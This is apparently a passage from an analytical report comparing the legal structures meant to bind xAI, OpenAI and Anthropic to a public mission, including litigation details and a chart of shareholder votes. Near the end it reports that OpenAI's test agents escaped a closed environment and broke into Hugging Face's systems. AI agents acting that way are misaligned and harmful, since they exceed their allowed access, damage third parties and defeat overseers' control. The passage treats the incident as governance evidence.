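xAI was still a plaintiff when the lawyers repeated the description on 22 May 2025. A footnote in the second amended complaint goes a long way towards explaining why. The court had restricted what they could change, and they wrote that, apart from tidying up and removing dismissed claims, they had left the text alone except in three claims. They also reserved the right to bring in facts that had developed after the first amended complaint. The end of xAI's status was older than that, so it was an error in the earlier filing, not a later development.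 The restriction explains why the lawyers copied the old text, but they could still have told the court that part of it was wrong.

There is no sign that Musk's side ever corrected the description. On 17 October 2025, nearly eight weeks after CNBC's report, OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment on four claims in the second amended complaint, which was therefore still in use. Musk's lawyers were still signing for both him and X.AI Corp. in April 2026.

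xAI described itself differently in another case. Three days after CNBC's report, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused a man named Xuechen Li of taking its trade secrets and called the company simply "a Nevada corporation". The phrase is accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a benefit corporation, so it does not prove that the publicity had changed anyone's habits.

OpenAI had little to gain from pressing the point, since it had made the same mistake in its own counterclaims. For judging Musk's candour, though, this version of the charge has the best evidence, because it rests on a date and a sworn statement rather than on a theory about charities or the profit motive. But an inaccurate description of xAI does not show that Musk was wrong about OpenAI.

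### What the jury heard about xAI

Neither side appears to have told the jury that xAI had once been a benefit corporation. Savitt asked Musk whether his companies were for-profit, and Musk said they were. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) lists the companies as Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X, while Piedmont Exedra lists xAI instead of X. xAI has been for-profit since 2023, including while it was a benefit corporation, so the question could not have revealed its change in status.

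OpenAI made the same argument in its closing. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had launched a for-profit competitor if he truly believed that advanced AI belonged in an open-source nonprofit. The jury could follow this argument without knowing about xAI's benefit status. A full account of that status might even have weakened the argument by showing that xAI had accepted a public purpose for a time.

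Both sides had reasons not to raise the subject. OpenAI could have used the amendment to suggest that Musk abandoned commitments when they became inconvenient. But its own business was a PBC by then, and jurors who learned how easily xAI had given up a similar status might have wondered how long OpenAI would keep its own. For Musk, raising the subject would have led to his sworn statement of November 2024. These are guesses about tactics, and the lawyers may have thought the point too minor to raise.

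The jury heard about xAI's conduct in other ways. Musk failed to keep the company's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). The defendants also raised the defence of unclean hands, under which a judge may refuse to grant an order to a plaintiff who has himself behaved wrongly in the matter in dispute. They argued that Musk had engaged in the conduct he was criticising. An amendment to xAI's charter would have been a poor basis for that defence, since it was unrelated to how OpenAI used Musk's donations.

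### The verdict and the appeal

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision on any of this. A nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. The parties disputed when he knew enough to sue. He testified that he had worried about OpenAI's leaders for years but saw no theft until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. He told the jury that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone having stolen it. Microsoft's lawyer countered with a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that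 OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that Altman had reassured him afterwards.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* quotes Molo as saying there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He was right that no one had ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, so the verdict neither cleared them nor supported him. No court has compared OpenAI's restructuring with xAI's change of status.

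Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court does not appear to have ruled. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn such findings. If Musk did win, the case could return to whether OpenAI held his donations in trust, which a court could decide without deciding anything about xAI's charter.

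## What holds a company to its mission

xAI needed only its board, its shareholders and a state filing to end its benefit-corporation status. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of two states before it could restructure, and it accepted conditions that still bind it. Both companies had declared a public purpose in their founding documents, but they differed in who could stop them from changing it.

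### What a mission form can do

A legal form can permit directors to forgo profit, oblige them to weigh other interests, signal the company's intentions, or lock in its purpose. Suppose a board is deciding whether to delay a new AI model for three months of safety tests. Permission protects directors who favor the delay against shareholders who would rather sell the model now. An obligation makes reluctant directors consider the tests. A signal attracts engineers and investors who want a company that would run them. A lock keeps a later board or a new owner from deleting the rules once a delay becomes expensive.

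xAI gained little permission from its status, because Nevada already let its directors consider the public. Delaware has no such general statute, so the permission is worth more to a company incorporated there. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch, Anthropic's PBC status protects its board from lawsuits by investors angry about decisions made for the sake of AI safety.

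xAI's directors had a real but modest obligation, since they could consider the company's neighbours and then choose the profitable course. Delaware boards have much the same freedom, although their duty sounds firmer. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Delaware public benefit corporation must "balance" its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Delaware law gives none of these a fixed weight.

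xAI's benefit-corporation status failed as a signal. A signal is more convincing if it costs the company something, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen took xAI's structure seriously, tracing both it and Anthropic's to concerns about AI safety. But xAI did little to advertise its status, and its lawyers introduced the company in court as a benefit corporation only after the status had ended.

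xAI also had a lock, but its own shareholders held the key. Such a lock can protect a mission from managers, or from a majority that cannot win over every class of shares. It offers no protection when the owners agree to drop the mission.

### Delaware makes leaving easier than Nevada does

When Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, an existing corporation needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become one, and a PBC needed two-thirds to give up that status. The state lowered the requirement for becoming a PBC to two-thirds in 2015 and abolished both special votes in 2020. The general rule for charter amendments now applies: the board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. The 2020 amendment also ended buyout rights for shareholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC.

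These changes made the form more attractive to companies with many shareholders, and easier to abandon. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote of every class, which is stricter than Delaware's rule despite Nevada's reputation for lax corporate law. A founder with 98% of the votes could be unable to abandon the form in Nevada because one small class objected, but would normally need no one else's votes in Delaware. Other classes there would get a separate vote only if the amendment harmed their particular rights or the charter gave them one.

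Delaware's reporting rule is also undemanding. Every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement describing its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done, but the board can choose those standards. A charter can require more, such as yearly reports, publication of the reports, or the use of an outside standard.

Delaware lets more shareholders sue than Nevada does. They can pool their holdings to reach the 2% threshold, and in a listed company they need only $2 million of shares if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At that valuation, listing reduced the stake needed to sue from $30 billion to $2 million. However, such a suit can enforce only the board's duty to balance interests, and a board with a record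 of having weighed them would be hard to defeat. Shareholders also could not use the suit to stop a majority from ending the company's benefit-corporation status.

It is hard to tell how unusual xAI's exit was. Nearly a fifth of the early benefit corporations in Murray's survey had dissolved, merged or become inactive, but that figure is not broken down to show how many gave up the status and stayed in business, as xAI did. Counting those would require reading each company's charter amendments.

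### The attorney general's role in a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote to turn it into a business. Its board can often change its future purposes, but a charitable trust generally still binds the assets the nonprofit already holds. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

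The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could therefore act without owning shares or being asked. She opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a PBC. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with California. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, described a year-and-a-half investigation in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

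Outsiders could also petition the two attorneys general. In April 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain sent them a public letter opposing the plan, and its signers included at least three Nobel laureates, as Weiss (2026) recounts in the Arizona State Law Journal. No official in Nevada's government would have been an obvious recipient for a similar letter about xAI.

This safeguard depends on the attorney general who enforces it. An attorney general has many other cases and may prefer a settlement to years in court. Jennings and Bonta both accepted conditions, so no judge ruled on whether the restructuring was lawful.

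Charity law also does little to regulate how an organisation describes itself. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University reports that OpenAI removed from its mission statement its commitment to safety and the idea of being "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors. The article presents this as an explicit sign that profit now ranks above safety, but the evidence is weaker than that because OpenAI's website still describes safety as part of its mission. The change does show that wording outside a charter may offer little assurance. California's terms protect the mission written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

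### OpenAI Group and its foundation

OpenAI's business arm, OpenAI Group, is a Delaware PBC, but its shareholders cannot make it an ordinary corporation by majority vote alone. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation must approve any change to the public benefit stated in the company's charter and any sale of the company's material assets. The foundation owns about 26% of the company, but these powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, not from the size of its stake.

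The same shares give the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove them, but that right is not exclusive, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison of OpenAI's old and new structures.

Before consenting to a change of mission or control, the foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. The memorandum gives him no veto, but he kept all his existing powers, and three weeks is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. Nobody outside xAI had a right to notice before it ended its benefit-corporation status.

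The memorandum's strictest terms concern safety. When OpenAI Group's board decides a safety or security matter, it may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stronger than Delaware's balancing rule, which would let the board weigh lost revenue against the risk. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.

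The ordinary balancing rule applies to other matters, such as prices or which products to build. Not For Private Gain treats this as a large loss, because the mission ranked above profit in every decision under the structure OpenAI used from 2019 to 2025.

The foundation is a weak point in the arrangement. Most of its powers last only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and trigger the 21 days' notice, although the list of events that require notice does not name it. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

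The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and the memorandum required a second such director within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September that OpenAI had not yet named one. That month the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The memorandum specifies a "current" director, which could be read to exclude a newcomer, but his appointment seems to serve the requirement's purpose.

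### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

No charity controls Anthropic. Its October 2026 prospectus splits control between two holders of special shares, which carry no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a share that elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

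Public investors share the other 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they buy. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. This insulates the company both from shareholders who want faster profits and from those who want more caution.

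Under Delaware's general rule, the founders have enough votes to approve an end to Anthropic's PBC status on their own. But the board has to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the board, so the founders and the trust would have to agree. The charter may require more than that, since changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. No state official has a role at Anthropic like the one California's attorney general has at OpenAI.

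The trust's majority is not guaranteed. 凤凰网 reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and put the matter to an employee vote. If the employees side with the committee, the trust can be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders elect. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the chief executive, who is also a founder, broke ties under the charter that applied before the public offering. This may be part of why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

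Investors have also had a way around the trust, Anthropic's main safeguard. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time. In early October 2026, loops could not find this mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how many votes an amendment would need.

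There is a reasonable case for such an override, because trustees can make bad decisions too. According to a paper on OpenAI and Anthropic described in the trade publication Governance Intelligence, letting investors overrule directors who are otherwise insulated from them reduces the risk of severe harm to investors, but may make those directors less effective at pursuing AI safety.

Much also depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. The trust can choose most of the directors, but management might never bring that decision to them.

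The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow outsiders' attempts to take over a board. The trust's share has no expiry date. KSL reports that if the trust's share passed to someone without a duty to the mission, the charter's public-benefit provisions would still bind the directors.

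### The locks compared

The table shows what it would take to end each company's commitment to its public purpose. The entries for Delaware companies assume that the charter does not require a higher vote.

| | Who must agree | Shareholder vote | Advance notice to outsiders | Who can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, until May 2024 | Board and shareholders | Two-thirds of every class or series | None | Shareholders, by withholding their votes |
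| Nonprofit with charitable assets | Board, and often a court or attorney general | None, as it has no shareholders | Varies by state | The state attorney general |
| Delaware PBC, private | Board and shareholders | A majority of outstanding voting shares | None | Shareholders, by withholding their votes |
| OpenAI Group | Board, shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation | A majority of outstanding voting shares | At least 21 days, to California's attorney general | The foundation and two attorneys general |
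| Anthropic | Board and shareholders | A majority, of which the founders hold 50.1% | Public securities filings | The trust, through the directors it elects |

xAI faced the highest shareholder vote in the table and still left. The size of the majority matters less than whether anyone with a vote has a reason to refuse. xAI's voters were its owners, who could all gain from a simpler company. OpenAI's foundation has a legal duty to the mission, and Anthropic's trustees have no shares that would rise in value.

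OpenAI's stronger protection comes from its past as a charity, not from being a PBC. A new AI company that registered as a Delaware PBC would get none of it. The company would have to write its own safeguards into its charter, as Anthropic did, and persuade investors to accept them.

### The AI Now Institute's study

The AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on the public, published a study of whether such structures change what companies do. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with each company's conduct. The three are useful to compare because their missions sound almost identical but their legal forms differ. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI went from nonprofit to PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust.

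She found that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising money whatever their charters require. She cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The pressure may come less from that loss than from Anthropic's spending commitments. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It is not about to run out of cash, but it needs enormous future sales, and that need supports Lévesque's argument better than the loss does.

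Her comparison is good evidence that a mission-based legal form does not guarantee different behaviour. It cannot show how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved as ordinary corporations. Choosing the leading companies also biases the result, because a company that repeatedly put its mission ahead of growth would be less likely to become one.

"Any tensions" is also too strong. Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was officially designated a supply-chain risk after asking the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Neither example proves that the legal form made the difference. The delays may have been short, and Anthropic may have expected its stance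 to win it customers and staff. But in both cases a company accepted some commercial cost, so the finding is better described as a strong tendency than as a rule.

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus is some evidence of that tendency. He concluded that Anthropic would slow its development of the most advanced models only if the whole industry did so, and that it played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A board with full legal permission to forgo profit may still decide it cannot afford to while its rivals carry on.

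In an outline of the study in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. But she thinks they also give campaigners new tools, mainly shareholder activism and the accountability that securities law requires of listed companies.

Activist shareholders are unlikely to win votes at Anthropic, because the founders' share outvotes everyone else combined. Lawsuits look more promising, given the $2 million threshold. Securities law could also help, since a listed company that misleads investors about something important can owe them damages. A board that advertised its mission in a prospectus and secretly ignored it would risk liability, but the damages would go to investors who lost money, not to the people the mission was supposed to benefit.

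Disclosure would have made the most difference at xAI. If the company had been publicly listed, it could not have dropped its benefit-corporation status and had this go unnoticed for 15 months. But disclosure would have informed the public without giving anyone outside the company a say in the decision.

### Whether the forms are empty

Critics go further than Lévesque. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' adoption of PBC status "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing", a display of virtue that holds off regulators and the public. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, made a more careful case in an article quoted by TIME. They welcomed companies' genuine efforts to develop AI responsibly, but argued that self-regulation is unenforceable without outside oversight when the potential profits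 are so large.

Defenders can reply that a mission-based legal form protects directors who already want to act well and gives outsiders a definite commitment to hold the company to, and that it was never meant to reform unwilling directors.

xAI gives the first part of that reply little support. There is no sign that its directors wanted to give up profit for the public's sake and needed protection from shareholders, and Musk, the likeliest person to overrule them, also ran the company.

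The second part works better, but only after the fact. LASST could show that xAI had misdescribed itself in court because the status was a legal fact with an end date. If Musk had only promised on a website to benefit society, there would have been no amendment to find, and nobody could have proved when the promise lapsed. The discovery embarrassed xAI but did not oblige it to restore the status or explain its loss.

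OpenAI is a harder case for the critics because its safety committee has real power. On 21 July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

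These were safety decisions, so OpenAI Group's board had a duty to consider only the mission in any that came before it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or his delegate ultimately decides whether it is safe to release. The committee therefore has to learn of a danger early enough to use its right to halt a model.

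Yet the October 2025 terms let outsiders such as the Not For Private Gain coalition point to the missing second director and the duty to disregard profit. The coalition also listed eight subjects for OpenAI's first public report on its mission, including the committee's part in the events before the break-in. It could have asked for much less under Delaware's standard rules, which allow a private statement every two years.

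Another objection is that these structures guard against the wrong people. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) notes that most mission forms protect directors from shareholders through defences against lawsuits, activist campaigns and board elections. It suggests that for a private AI company, other groups in the technology industry may be the bigger threat. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but an employee revolt and investor pressure led to his return four days later. An outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so the episode was not a straightforward contest between mission and profit. It still showed that employees and investors can force the reversal of a decision that a board has full legal power to make.

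In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a PBC that made the chatbot Pi, including two of its three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Such a deal did not require Inflection to amend its charter or give up its PBC status. Its directors were entitled to put the public benefit ahead of Microsoft's money, but they could not prevent the engineers from leaving.
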